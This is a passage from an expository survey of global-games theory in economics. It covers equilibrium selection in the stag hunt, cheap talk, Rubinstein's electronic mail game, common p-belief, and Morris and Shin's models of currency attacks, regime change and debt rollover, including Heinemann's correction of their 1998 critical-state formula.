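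In 1989, Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen proposed comparing how much doubt each equilibrium can withstand. In the stag hunt, this amounts to assuming that each of the other two hunters independently chooses stag with probability 1/2. Both choose stag with probability 1/4, so the cutoff is 1/4. In a 1990 paper, Güth instead reduced the problem to a game between two players, each of whom believes that everyone else will do what the other player does. Each hunter then expects the other two to make the same choice, which gives a cutoff of 1/2.

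| Method | Belief at the cutoff about the other two | Choose hare if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| Global game | Each hunts stag with probability 1/2, with some correlation | 1/3 |
| Harsanyi and Selten | Each hunts stag with probability 0.62, independently | about 0.38 |
| Güth and Kalkofen | Each hunts stag with probability 1/2, independently | 1/4 |
| Güth | Both hunt stag or both hunt hare, with probability 1/2 each | 1/2 |

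Three of these methods give each of the other two hunters a 50% chance of choosing stag, and differ only in how closely they link the two choices. In the global game, the link comes from the signals. If one of the other hunters has a higher signal than mine, my own signal was probably too low, so the third hunter's signal is more likely to be higher than mine too. The other two are therefore more likely to choose the same action than if they tossed independent coins, but they are not certain to.

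The differences grow with group size. If ten hunters must all take part, the cutoff is 0.1 in the global game, about 0.18 under Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance, and 0.002 under Güth and Kalkofen's method. It stays at 1/2 under Güth's own method, which Carlsson and van Damme found counterintuitive because a larger group should make the stag riskier. They preferred the global game because it derives the correlation from a stated account of what each hunter observes, while the other methods assume it. That advantage holds only where people have separate readings of a common payoff.

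### Why players can end up worse off

In the limit of small noise, players stay out whenever θ is below 1/2, even though both would gain by investing together whenever θ is above 0. The loss is largest just below 1/2, where each player forgoes almost 0.5.

The two thresholds differ because the efficient choice depends only on the payoffs when everyone invests and when nobody does, while a player at the cutoff must also weigh the participation rates in between, including those at which investing loses money. Morris and Shin conclude that the selected outcome will not be efficient in general. For example, if a stag hunt pays each of ten hunters 1 only when all of them take part, they all choose hare even when it is worth only 0.11.

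The global game has only one equilibrium, so players who reach an inefficient outcome can't escape it just by becoming more optimistic, as they might in a model with several equilibria. They would need better payoffs, different information or some way of acting together. Morris and Shin treat the global-game outcome as a benchmark for what happens without such help, and note that repeated play and other institutions often let people do better.

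### When talking first helps

The simplest way to help the players would be to let them talk before they choose. Economists call such talk "cheap" when it does not directly affect payoffs and binds nobody. Joseph Farrell argued that a promise to invest is credible if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test, under which the speaker must want the listener to believe the promise only if it is true.

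*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) shows how important Aumann's test is when one player has private information. Two firms each decide whether to invest. An investing firm receives 100 if the other invests too, and nothing otherwise. Firm 2's cost of investing is 90. Firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only firm 1 knows which. Firm 1 never invests if its cost is 110. Firm 2 therefore expects at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10 from investing, so without talk neither firm invests.

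Now suppose that each firm loses 1 whenever the other invests, perhaps because it has to adapt to its partner's new software. If firm 1 can announce its cost, there is an equilibrium in which it tells the truth and both firms invest when the cost is 90. A firm with a cost of 110 has no reason to lie, because it would lose 1 if it persuaded the other to invest.

If each firm instead gains 1 whenever the other invests, this equilibrium disappears. A high-cost firm 1 would now claim to have a low cost so that firm 2 invests, and would gain 1 without investing itself. Firm 2 can therefore no longer believe the claim, and neither firm invests in any equilibrium, even though the change raises each low-cost firm's payoff from joint investment from 9 to 11.

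Bank depositors are in the second situation. Each wants the others to leave their money in the bank, whether or not she plans to withdraw her own, so a promise not to withdraw is not credible by Aumann's test. Baliga and Morris acknowledge that an experiment by Gary Charness seems to support Farrell's more lenient view when payoffs are common knowledge.

Their negative result is also limited to cases in which only one player has private information and the other has just two actions. In one of their counterexamples, both firms have private costs of 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and both can send a message. Firms with a cost of 90 send one message, and all others send another. Two firms with costs of 90 can then recognise each other and invest. Without messages they never would, because each needs a 90% chance that the other will invest, and the one firm in six with a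 cost of 110 never does. A firm with a cost of 110 does not copy their message, because its own gives it a 1/2 chance that the other firm will invest, while theirs would give it only a 1/3 chance.

Morris and Shin apply the same test to the investment game with private signals, adding a payoff δ that each player receives if the other invests. If δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both players report their signals truthfully and invest whenever their combined estimate of θ is above −δ. When δ = 0, as in the original game, they invest whenever they expect θ to be above 0, which is efficient. If δ is positive, a player who does not intend to invest still wants the other to invest, so truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium, although partly informative messages may still be better than none. Even when a truthful equilibrium exists, there is another in which players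 expect each other to ignore the messages and go back to the cutoff of 1/2.

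## Why does a small gap in common knowledge matter so much?

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who exchange messages before a game. Their messages almost always arrive, but the players fail to coordinate even after a hundred confirmations. This result and Carlsson and van Damme's theorem both come from the difference between knowing a fact and having common knowledge of it.

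### The electronic mail game

Ann and Bob each choose A or B. Chance selects game a with probability 0.6 and game b with probability 0.4. The players do best if both choose A in game a and both choose B in game b, but anyone who chooses B alone loses 2. (Rubinstein used letters for the payoffs and assumed only that this loss is larger than the gain from coordinating.)

| A player's payoff | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
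|---|---|---|
| A in game a | 1 | 0 |
| B in game a | −2 | 0 |
| A in game b | 0 | 0 |
| B in game b | −2 | 1 |

Game b is the investment game with θ = 1/3 and every payoff tripled. Action B is investing, and action A is staying out.

Only Ann learns which game they are in. If it is game b, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. Bob's computer automatically confirms it, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of going missing, which ends the exchange. On average, 99 messages get through. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action.

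In game a, Ann chooses A, which is never worse for her there than B. The rest follows by induction:

- Bob's computer has sent nothing. Either they are in game a (probability 0.6), or they are in game b and Ann's message went missing (probability 0.004). Bob is more than 99% sure of game a, so he chooses A.
- Ann's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message went missing or Bob's confirmation did. The chance that hers did is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099), or 50.25%, and in that case Bob chooses A. Even if he were certain to choose B otherwise, B would be worth only 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025 = −0.51 to her. She chooses A, although she knows that they are in game b.
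- Bob's computer has sent one confirmation and received no reply. He thinks it slightly more likely that his confirmation went missing than that Ann's reply did. If it did, Ann is in the position just described and chooses A, so he chooses A too.

The same odds apply at every later count, so Ann and Bob choose A however many messages they exchange. (There is another equilibrium, in which both always choose B. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2018), in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, note that it disappears if joint B costs the players something in game a.)

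### Why more confirmations don't help

When Ann's first message arrives, Bob knows that they are in game b. When his confirmation arrives, Ann knows that he knows. When her next message arrives, he knows that she knows that he knows. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but common knowledge requires every level, and whoever sends the last message cannot be sure it arrived. That doubt matters because each player's choice at one message count depends on the other's choice at the next lower count, down to the case where Bob has received no message.

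The game is a version of the coordinated attack problem from computer science, in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only through messengers who may get lost. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) shows that the generals could do well if they simply followed orders. For Ann and Bob, the orders would be for Ann to choose B whenever they are in game b, and for Bob to choose B whenever he has received a message. In game b, this succeeds 99% of the time.

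But Ann chooses after looking at her screen. In about 2% of cases she sees no confirmation, so she thinks that Bob probably missed her message and will choose A. She would then abandon the plan, so Bob would become cautious when his own confirmation goes unanswered, and the induction starts again.

Ann and Bob would do better with fewer messages. Suppose Ann's computer sends a single message and Bob's never replies. Ann is then always 99% sure that it arrived, so her expected payoff from B is 0.99 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.97, and the plan that failed with confirmations is now an equilibrium.

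### Common p-belief

In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) introduced a measure of how close a group comes to common knowledge of an event. A group p-believes an event if every member gives it a probability of at least p. The event is common p-belief if the group p-believes it, p-believes that the group p-believes it, and so on without end.

Monderer and Samet proved that a single check can replace the endless list of conditions for common p-belief. An event is p-evident if the group p-believes it whenever it is true. An event E is common p-belief in a given situation exactly when some p-evident event F is true in that situation and the group p-believes E whenever F is true.

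To see why such an F is enough, suppose it is true. Then everyone p-believes E. Everyone also p-believes F, and F ensures that everyone p-believes E, so everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes E. Repeating this step gives every higher level of belief, so E is common p-belief. Conversely, if E is common p-belief, that fact can serve as F. Mathematicians call this a fixed-point result because everyone p-believes F whenever F is true.

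Suppose Ann sends Bob a single message, which he does not confirm. If the message arrives, Bob is certain that it did and Ann believes with 99% probability that it did, so game b is common 0.99-belief.

With automatic confirmations, no set of outcomes in game b can serve as F for any p of 1/2 or more. Any such set has an outcome with the fewest messages. If only Ann's first message was sent in that outcome, Bob thinks they are probably in game a. If more were sent, one of the players thinks it more likely than not that the exchange stopped one message earlier, which is outside the set. Either way, one player gives the set a probability below 1/2.

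Monderer and Samet also showed that common p-belief is the right approximation to common knowledge for predicting behaviour. A strict equilibrium of a finite game whose payoffs are common knowledge is still an equilibrium when the payoffs are common p-belief, for some p below 1. Players can therefore have a little doubt at every level, but even a thousand levels of complete certainty may not be enough if the next one fails.

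### Ten layers of belief that θ is above 0.2

We can now do the same calculation for the investment game with private signals, following Morris and Shin. A player with signal x gives probability Φ((x − k)/σ) to θ being at least k. This is at least p when x is at least k + σΦ⁻¹(p). To be equally confident that the other player's signal is above some bar, a player needs a signal that exceeds the bar by √2σΦ⁻¹(p). So n layers of p-belief that θ is at least k require both signals to be at least

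k + σΦ⁻¹(p) × (1 + (n − 1)√2).

If p is above 1/2, Φ⁻¹(p) is positive, so each layer raises the required signal by the same amount. No signal is high enough for every layer, so it is never common p-belief that θ is above any given number, even minus one million.

The fixed-point result gives the same answer more quickly. The event that both signals are above some number is not p-evident for any p above 1/2, because a player whose signal is only just above that number thinks the other's is about as likely to be below it as above it. If p is 1/2 or less, the later layers add no further requirement, and common p-belief is easy to reach.

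Suppose σ is 0.006 and both players see a signal of 0.4. The table shows the signal each player needs to reach a given number of layers of 99% belief that θ is at least 0.2.

| Layers of 99% belief | Lowest signal that is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.234 |
| 5 | 0.293 |
| 10 | 0.392 |
| 11 | 0.411 |

Both players are at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that the other is at least 99% sure, and so on for ten layers. If it were common knowledge that θ is above 0.2, joint investment would be an equilibrium. Yet neither player invests, because both signals are below the cutoff of 1/2. With σ = 0.001, there would be 61 such layers, and still neither would invest.

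### Why the risk-dominated equilibrium is the one that falls

Gaps in common knowledge threaten some equilibria more than others. Morris, Rob and Shin (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, call an equilibrium p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player believes the others will play their part with probability at least p. The lower the p for which this holds, the more doubt about the others' actions the equilibrium can withstand.

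At θ = 0.4, joint investment is 0.6-dominant and staying out is 0.4-dominant. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is p-dominant for some p below 1/2.

Shin and colleagues compare this number with the belief potential of the players' information. This measure starts from an event in which an action is dominant, such as game a for action A. In any other situation, one player may believe with probability at least p that the other believes with probability at least p, and so on, that the event is true. The belief potential is the largest p for which such a chain of beliefs exists in every situation. An equilibrium that is p-dominant for some p below the belief potential is the only one that survives.

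At every step of the induction in the e-mail game, a player assigns a probability of at least 50.25% to the other choosing A. In game b, a probability above 1/3 is enough to make A the better choice, so choosing A spreads to every message count. If the loss from choosing B alone were 0.5 instead of 2, the probability would have to exceed 2/3, and the induction would stop when Ann had sent one unconfirmed message. If Bob chose B after receiving that message, B would be worth 0.4975 − 0.5 × 0.5025 ≈ 0.25 to her. There would then be an equilibrium in which they coordinate on B almost every time they are in game b. This is why Rubinstein needed the loss to exceed the gain.

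In the investment game, a player with any signal assigns probability just under 1/2 to the other player's signal being at least slightly higher, and the same probability to its being at least slightly lower. Chains of these beliefs connect every signal to both dominance regions, where one action is best whatever the other player does. Investing therefore spreads down from the high region as long as it is worthwhile when the other player invests with probability just under 1/2. Not investing spreads up from the low region in the same way, and the two meet at θ = 1/2.

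A result by Atsushi Kajii and Morris explains why risk-dominant equilibria are so much safer. Suppose two players share a prior belief that gives an event probability 1 − δ. For any p below 1/2, the event is then common p-belief with probability at least

1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p),

whatever signals or messages the players receive. With δ = 1% and p = 0.4, this is 97%. For p of 1/2 or more there is no such guarantee. Morris and Shin point out that even an event with a prior probability close to 1 might never be common 1/2-belief, as happens with automatic confirmations when game a is very unlikely but lost messages are rarer still.

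They use the result to show what would help the generals. Suppose that a player who chooses A while the other chooses B also loses 2, so that each shares the other's loss. Joint B in game b is then 0.4-dominant. If game a has a probability of only 1%, there is an equilibrium in which both choose B at least 97% of the time, under any system of messages. (Whether an equilibrium can survive every small perturbation in larger games is a harder problem; see "Does the shape of the noise decide the outcome in larger games?".)

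### Does anyone reason through so many layers?

An investor is unlikely to check ten layers of belief, let alone endlessly many. Morris and Shin anticipated the objection that their theory requires "hyper-rationality". They reply that the layers are the analyst's way of describing the players' information, and that the players need not think in these terms. Someone who follows the Laplacian rule stays out at θ = 0.4 without considering what anyone believes about anyone else. The rule also works in the e-mail game, where B is worth −0.5 against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action.

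This is a good answer to the objection that the prediction depends on impossible calculations, but it doesn't show that people start from a coin toss. A player who ignored the noise and treated 0.4 as common knowledge might well invest. We need experiments to find out how many steps of reasoning people take in practice (see "Do people and markets behave as the theory predicts?").

Morris and Shin also concede that one of their assumptions is hard to defend literally. Their theory was meant to avoid assuming common knowledge, yet its players have common knowledge of the prior and of how the noise works, though not of θ. Morris and Shin defend the noisy signals as a manageable way to generate a rich set of beliefs about beliefs. On that view, the model's value depends on whether real beliefs have a similar structure, with little common p-belief above 1/2.

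### What players would need to observe

The coordination failure in the e-mail game survives some changes to the game. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that it persists when the timing of messages is more realistic, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. He thought it might persist even when players choose whether to communicate. But Grafenhofer and Kuhle cite a model by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson in which messages are voluntary and costly, and several equilibria return. Rubinstein noted that they also return if the number of messages is limited.

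Another remedy is to inform both players in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* uses a mediator to do this, and the players can coordinate on the riskier action if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose the mediator sends each player one message in game b, and the two messages fail independently. With the payoffs used here, a player who receives a message needs to be at least 2/3 sure that the other did too, so each message could fail up to 1/3 of the time without preventing coordination.

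Grafenhofer and Kuhle instead let each player see the other's message count, much as a general might watch his messenger cross the first valley safely. The count a player sees is usually exact, but sometimes, say 5% of the time, it is one too high. In one equilibrium, Ann ignores the count she sees and chooses B if her own computer has sent at least two messages. Bob chooses B if he sees a count of at least two for Ann and his own computer has sent at least one.

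Suppose Bob has sent one confirmation, received no reply, and sees a count of two. The glimpse makes him about 95% sure that his confirmation arrived, when he would otherwise think it had probably gone missing, and B is worth about 0.85 to him. Ann can be certain that Bob will choose B whenever her count is at least two. Similar equilibria exist for every higher threshold, and always choosing A also remains an equilibrium. So very precise private information can restore multiple equilibria if part of it is about what the other player has seen. Grafenhofer and Kuhle proved this only for the e-mail game and left continuous signals to later research.

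Uncertainty about when a message will arrive is less of an obstacle than uncertainty about whether it will arrive at all. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) describes two generals without clocks who want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. Around noon, one sends the other an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take one or two hours. By the usual definition, the news does not become common knowledge before sundown, because there is no moment when both generals can be sure that it has.

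Gonczarowski and Moses define common knowledge in terms of events instead of moments. The sender knows, when sending the message, that the receiver will know the news when receiving it, and so on. Under this definition the news is common knowledge, and there is an equilibrium in which both generals prepare in time. They do not count the e-mail game among the problems they have solved, because its players do fail to act as they would with common knowledge.

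Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, study people on a network who each receive one signal about whether a risky action is worthwhile. Each person sees all the signals within a certain distance and gains from the action only if all their immediate neighbours take it too. If people stand in a line and see 100 places in each direction, each sees 201 signals, and a neighbour sees all but one of them. On a square grid, each person sees 20,201 signals within the same distance, and a neighbour sees all but 201 of them.

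Neighbours on the line share a larger fraction of what they see than neighbours on the grid, yet they fail to coordinate on the risky action. If that action requires enough confidence in one's neighbours, everyone on the line plays safe, however far they can see. A single unseen signal is unpredictable, so someone whose evidence is only just good enough worries that a neighbour's falls just short. That worry spreads from neighbour to neighbour, as it did from one message count to the next in the e-mail game. On the grid, the 201 unseen signals are predictable as a group, much like the share of heads in 201 coin tosses. If people on the grid can see far enough, there is an equilibrium in which they almost always take the risky action when it is worthwhile.

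## What did Morris and Shin's model of currency attacks add?

Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, brought global games into the study of financial crises. A government that pegs its currency fixes the exchange rate against another currency, and has to buy its own currency at that rate when traders sell. Speculative attacks broke European pegs in 1992 and the Mexican peso's peg in 1994. By most accounts, the European pegs had been vulnerable for at least two years and the Mexican peg for perhaps a year. If enough traders had sold together at any point in those periods, the pegs would have broken, so vulnerability alone doesn't explain when the attacks came.

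The first modellers of currency crises assumed that an economy's fundamentals kept deteriorating, and predicted when the inevitable collapse would come. Later modellers dropped this trend. According to *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, dropping it made the timing of an attack arbitrary. For example, *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld 1995) describes an economy in which high unemployment may lead to a crisis that speculators cause by expecting it. Morris and Shin kept this kind of model but gave each speculator a private signal.

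### The peg, the speculators and the government

The state of the economy, θ, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning a stronger economy. Without government intervention, the exchange rate would be f(θ), which rises with θ. The government pegs the rate at e*, which is at least as high as f(θ) in every state.

The model has a continuum of speculators (for large traders, see "Does the shape of the noise decide the outcome in larger games?"). Each either does nothing or sells one unit of the currency short, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back more cheaply. Selling short costs t, so a speculator who does so earns e* − f(θ) − t if the government abandons the peg and loses t if it doesn't.

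The government gets a benefit v from keeping the peg and incurs a cost c(α, θ) to defend it, where α is the share of speculators who attack. The cost rises with α and falls with θ. The government moves last, after seeing θ and α, and abandons the peg if the cost is at least v. Speculators can work this out in advance, so all they need to know about the government is the critical share a(θ), the smallest share of attackers that makes it abandon the peg in state θ.

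Suppose e* = 1, f(θ) = θ, t = 0.1, v = 0.8 and c(α, θ) = 1 + α − θ. The government then gives up when α is at least θ − 0.2. There are three ranges of fundamentals:

- **Unstable (θ up to 0.2).** Defending the peg costs at least 0.8 even if nobody attacks, so the government gives up whatever the speculators do.
- **Ripe for attack (θ between 0.2 and 0.9).** The peg survives if few speculators attack and falls if all of them do. When it falls, each attacker makes a profit.
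- **Stable (θ of 0.9 or more).** The speculators could still force the government to give up, but the currency would fall by no more than 0.1, so attacking would not be worth the cost.

If everyone knows θ, the middle range has two equilibria, one in which everyone attacks and one in which nobody does. The outer ranges are the dominance regions. Unlike players in the investment game, speculators attack when their signals are low.

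### Three lemmas and a theorem

Each speculator's signal x is equally likely to be anywhere between θ − ε and θ + ε, and the errors are independent. Morris and Shin prove in three steps that there is then only one critical state.

Lemma 1 establishes that attacks are strategic complements. If more speculators attack at every signal, the peg falls in more states, so attacking becomes more profitable for everyone.

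Lemma 2 considers the case where every speculator attacks at signals below k. It states that u(k), the expected profit from attacking for a speculator whose signal is exactly k, falls as k rises. The critical share is higher in better states, so raising k never improves the attack's chance of success. The profit from a successful attack also shrinks, because a stronger currency would fall less.

At very low k, the speculator knows that the peg will fall, so u(k) is positive. At very high k, attacking could never cover its cost, so u(k) is negative. It therefore equals zero at exactly one signal, x*.

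Lemma 3 shows that in every equilibrium, speculators attack at signals below x* and hold back at signals above it. For any equilibrium, let L be the lowest signal at which some speculators hold back, and H the highest at which some attack. At signal L, holding back must be at least as good as attacking. If only speculators with signals below L attacked, there would be no more attackers than before, so by Lemma 1 attacking would be no more attractive. The payoff from attacking at signal L in that case, u(L), is therefore at most zero, so L is at least x* by Lemma 2. The same argument from the other side shows that H is at most x*. Since L cannot be above H, L, H and x* must all be equal.

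Theorem 1 follows because the share of speculators who attack falls from 1 to 0 as θ rises from x* − ε to x* + ε, while the share needed to break the peg rises. The two shares are equal at only one state, θ*, and the government abandons the peg if and only if θ is at or below θ*.

With ε = 0.04, the example gives x* = 0.786 and θ* = 0.779. When θ is 0.75, about 94% of speculators attack, and the peg falls because only 55% were needed. When θ is 0.81, about 19% attack. The government keeps the peg because 61% were needed to break it, and each attacker loses 0.1.

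Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, reached the same result by iterated elimination. Their proof covers a broader class of distributions, although some of these still allow several equilibria. They also found that where the critical state is unique, speculators can't coordinate on a sunspot, an irrelevant event that they all see, because a dominated strategy is dominated whatever the sunspot. Speculators' uncertainty about what else the others have observed prevents coordination, and seeing the same sunspot doesn't reduce it.

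### The critical state when noise is small

The Laplacian rule gives the critical state as the noise vanishes. If every share of attackers is equally likely, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − a(θ*). A speculator at the cutoff must be indifferent, so the expected gain equals the cost:

(1 − a(θ*))(e* − f(θ*)) = t.

In the example, this becomes (1.2 − θ*)(1 − θ*) = 0.1, so θ* is about 0.77.

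Theorem 2 of the 1998 paper gave a different condition for the critical state, f(θ*) = e* − 2t, which amounts to giving every attack a 50% chance of success at the cutoff. Morris and Shin reasoned that the cutoff signal and the critical state become equal as the noise vanishes, so the true state should be equally likely to lie on either side of θ*. Heinemann (2000), in a comment also titled *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, showed that the two sides are equally likely only if the critical share is one half.

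The distance between x* and θ* does shrink to zero, but so does the range of states that the speculator considers possible. The probability that the attack succeeds therefore depends on where θ* lies within that range. With ε = 0.04, the speculator at the cutoff thinks θ is between 0.746 and 0.826. The critical state θ* is 0.779, which is 42% of the way up this range, so the attack succeeds with probability 42%. As ε shrinks to zero, this probability approaches 43%, not 50%. The original proof overlooked that x* and θ* both change with ε.

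The mistake affected the paper's policy conclusions because the faulty condition omits a(θ). The table shows how the critical state responds to three changes in the example.

| Change | Critical state, corrected | Critical state, 1998 formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Cost of attacking rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Larger reserves raise the critical share by 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
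| Speculators' funds double, halving the critical share | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Morris and Shin had concluded that "hot money", the funds available for speculation, hardly matters when speculators are well informed, so they expected capital controls to work best when observers disagree widely about the fundamentals. Heinemann showed that controls which raise the critical share also work when the noise is tiny. He also changed the advice on taxing currency trades. The 1998 formula implied that a small tax has a large effect only if the size of the devaluation varies little with the state. In the corrected version, the effect also depends on how quickly the critical share rises with the state. Morris and Shin accepted the correction in their survey. Theorem 1 did not depend on the faulty formula.

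### A simpler version: regime change

Economists often work with a simpler version, the basic regime-change game, in which a status quo falls if enough people attack it. A successful attack always gains 1, and the critical share of attackers is θ itself. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, list currency attacks, bank runs, debt crises and political change among the uses of such games. The state θ must be able to fall below 0, where the status quo collapses without an attack, and to rise above 1, where even an attack by everyone fails.

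Putting a(θ) = θ and a gain of 1 into the condition gives 1 − θ* = t, so the critical state is

θ* = 1 − t.

If attacking costs 0.2, the status quo falls in every state up to 0.8. If it costs 0.4, it falls only up to 0.6.

We can check this with signals that are accurate to within 0.1. If attacking costs 0.2, people attack when their signals are below 0.86. Someone with exactly that signal thinks θ is between 0.76 and 0.96, so they see a 20% chance that it is below 0.8. That is just enough to justify paying 0.2 for a chance to gain 1. If attacking costs 0.4, the cutoff signal is 0.62, and the chance of success at that signal is 40%. Heinemann and Illing show that when the gain is fixed and the state and signals are uniformly distributed, the amount of noise does not affect the critical state.

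| Cost of attacking | If everyone knows θ | With private signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Either outcome possible for θ between 0 and 1 | Status quo falls for θ up to 0.8 |
| 0.4 | Either outcome possible for θ between 0 and 1 | Status quo falls for θ up to 0.6 |

When everyone knows θ, doubling the cost changes nothing, because each attacker is certain that the others will attack too and that the gain of 1 exceeds the cost of 0.4. Attackers with private signals know they might pay the cost and fail, so its size affects what they do.

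### Reserves and the timing of attacks

MIT OpenCourseWare slides credit the 1998 paper with intuitive predictions of this kind and with starting a large applied literature. The prediction about reserves best shows how the model differs from a simple calculation of strength. In the limit of small noise, there are no states in which reserves let a central bank withstand an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, so an analyst who valued reserves by counting such states would give them no value. Reserves help only by changing what speculators expect of each other.

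In the currency example with θ = 0.75, everyone attacks before the reserves grow, and the peg falls. After they grow, the critical share rises from 55% to 65%. A unanimous attack would still succeed, but nobody attacks because the critical state has dropped to 0.73. Morris and Shin describe this as building confidence, and suggest that a line of credit from foreign banks, like the one Argentina had arranged, could have the same effect.

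The model also suggests why an attack starts when it does. Suppose θ drifts slowly down from 0.85. The peg is ripe for attack the whole time, but nothing happens until θ reaches 0.77. Then almost everyone attacks, although the economy is barely weaker than it was the day before. Timing is also the theme of Morris and Shin's *A Theory of the Onset of Currency Attacks* (1998). They argue that speculators' actions reinforce each other and that fragmented media give speculators slightly different information, so an economist can track their beliefs in the same way as the fundamentals.

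Morris and Shin suggested that news people interpret in different ways could also trigger a crisis. Their examples include rumours of political trouble in the Mexican province of Chiapas in 1994 and doubts about the Maastricht treaty in 1992. They thought such news could have this effect even if no investor believed it revealed anything about the economy, because it would end common knowledge that the peg was sustainable.

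This second answer is weaker than the first because private noise makes collapse certain only in the lower part of the ripe range. Above θ*, it rules out an attack that common knowledge would have allowed, as Heinemann and Illing pointed out when they questioned the paper's advice on public announcements (see "Should an authority tell the public what it knows?"). Losing common knowledge could therefore have saved a peg in a fairly good state.

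Both answers also go beyond the model, in which speculators choose only once. In reality, speculators can see that a peg has survived so far and may learn from this (see "What happens when prices, policies and past attacks reveal information?"). Private noise may also not be the only explanation of timing. *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?* argues that knowing the fundamentals will or might deteriorate already narrows the scope for multiple equilibria.

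### The case against models with several equilibria

In *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, Morris and Shin argued that economists should also stop assuming common knowledge in the many other macroeconomic models where people choose between a safe action and a risky one. In these models, the risky action pays more when the fundamentals are better and when fewer people play safe. If private information is accurate enough, such a model has only one equilibrium.

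Morris and Shin's bank-run example shows how having a single equilibrium lets economists weigh a policy's benefits against its drawbacks. When everyone knows the return, a 10% penalty on early withdrawals leaves both equilibria in place at a log return of 0.5. With nearly exact private signals, patient depositors run if the log return is below 0.5 without the penalty, and below about 0.39 with it, so the penalty prevents runs at the returns in between. A penalty of about 39% would lower the cutoff to 0 and prevent every inefficient run. But depositors who need their money early would have to pay it too, which makes the deposit less valuable to them.

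The argument also changes how to interpret past banking panics. Gary Gorton found that panics in the United States between 1863 and 1914 fitted the view that depositors run when their perceived risk passes a threshold. He contrasted this with the view that panics are random shifts in belief. Morris and Shin replied that a self-fulfilling panic would show the same pattern, because depositors have most reason to fear each other's withdrawals when banks are weak. We therefore cannot infer from a correlation between panics and bad fundamentals whether depositors would have run if they had expected others to stay.

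That point also limits Morris and Shin's own case, since modellers who rely on sunspots can simply assume the same correlation. They therefore looked for a prediction that would be harder for sunspot models to reproduce, and proposed that public news should move outcomes more than its content alone would justify (see "How much public information brings several equilibria back?"). Testing this requires data on what people knew in common when they acted (see "Do people and markets behave as the theory predicts?"). Andrew Atkeson, who discussed the paper when it was presented, raised a different problem, which was that the model has no market prices for people to learn from (see "What happens when prices, policies and past attacks reveal information?").

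### When better collateral makes debt worth less

Morris and Shin's survey applies the method to the price of debt. Many investors have lent to a project, and each must decide whether to roll over the loan, leaving the money in, or pull out. An investor who rolls over receives 1 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. One who pulls out receives the collateral, worth κ (kappa), which is between 0 and 1. The project succeeds if the share of investors who pull out is no more than θ/z, so a larger z makes it more vulnerable to withdrawals.

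An investor at the cutoff thinks every share of withdrawals is equally likely, and so gives the project a θ/z chance of success. Rolling over is then worth θ/z and pulling out is worth κ. The critical state is therefore

θ* = zκ.

When the noise is small, the project fails at or below this state and succeeds above it. More collateral gives investors more when the project fails, but it also makes the project fail more often because it raises the payoff from pulling out.

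If P(zκ) is the probability that θ is at or below zκ, the value of the debt before anyone has a signal is

V = 1 − (1 − κ)P(zκ).

Morris and Shin plot this for z = 10 and a θ that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Collateral κ | Probability of failure | Value of the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | almost 100% | 0.30 |
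| 0.5 | almost 100% | 0.50 |

Debt with collateral of 0.2 is worth less than half as much as debt with almost none. Its value returns to 0.50 only when the collateral alone is worth 0.50. The effect depends on how vulnerable the project is. With z = 1 and the same distribution of θ, the value given by the formula rises with every increase in collateral, because withdrawals then do too little damage for the second effect to dominate.

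Morris and Shin hoped that coordination problems of this kind would explain why the standard theory of risky debt, which Robert Merton published in 1974, tends to overprice debt, especially the riskiest. In that theory, a borrower defaults when its assets fall to a given level. This leaves out the chance that lenders will abandon a borrower who could have survived.

In *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria*, Morris and Shin add that the level at which lenders pull out can change. In their example, all lenders see the project's most recent state before they get their private signals about the next one. A bad recent state makes the next state likely to be bad, and it also raises the level at which lenders pull out. Close to the point of collapse, this second effect makes the probability of failure increase up to about 1.66 times as fast as it would with a fixed level.

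Morris and Shin (2016) later used the same reasoning in *Illiquidity Component of Credit Risk* to split a bank's credit risk into insolvency risk and illiquidity risk, which is the probability that a run causes the bank to fail when it would otherwise have survived. In the debt example with κ = 0.2, the project would fail even without withdrawals if θ is below 0, which has a probability of 50%. Withdrawals cause it to fail if θ is between 0 and 2, which has a probability of 48%.

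### Bank runs in which more withdrawals can reduce the urge to run

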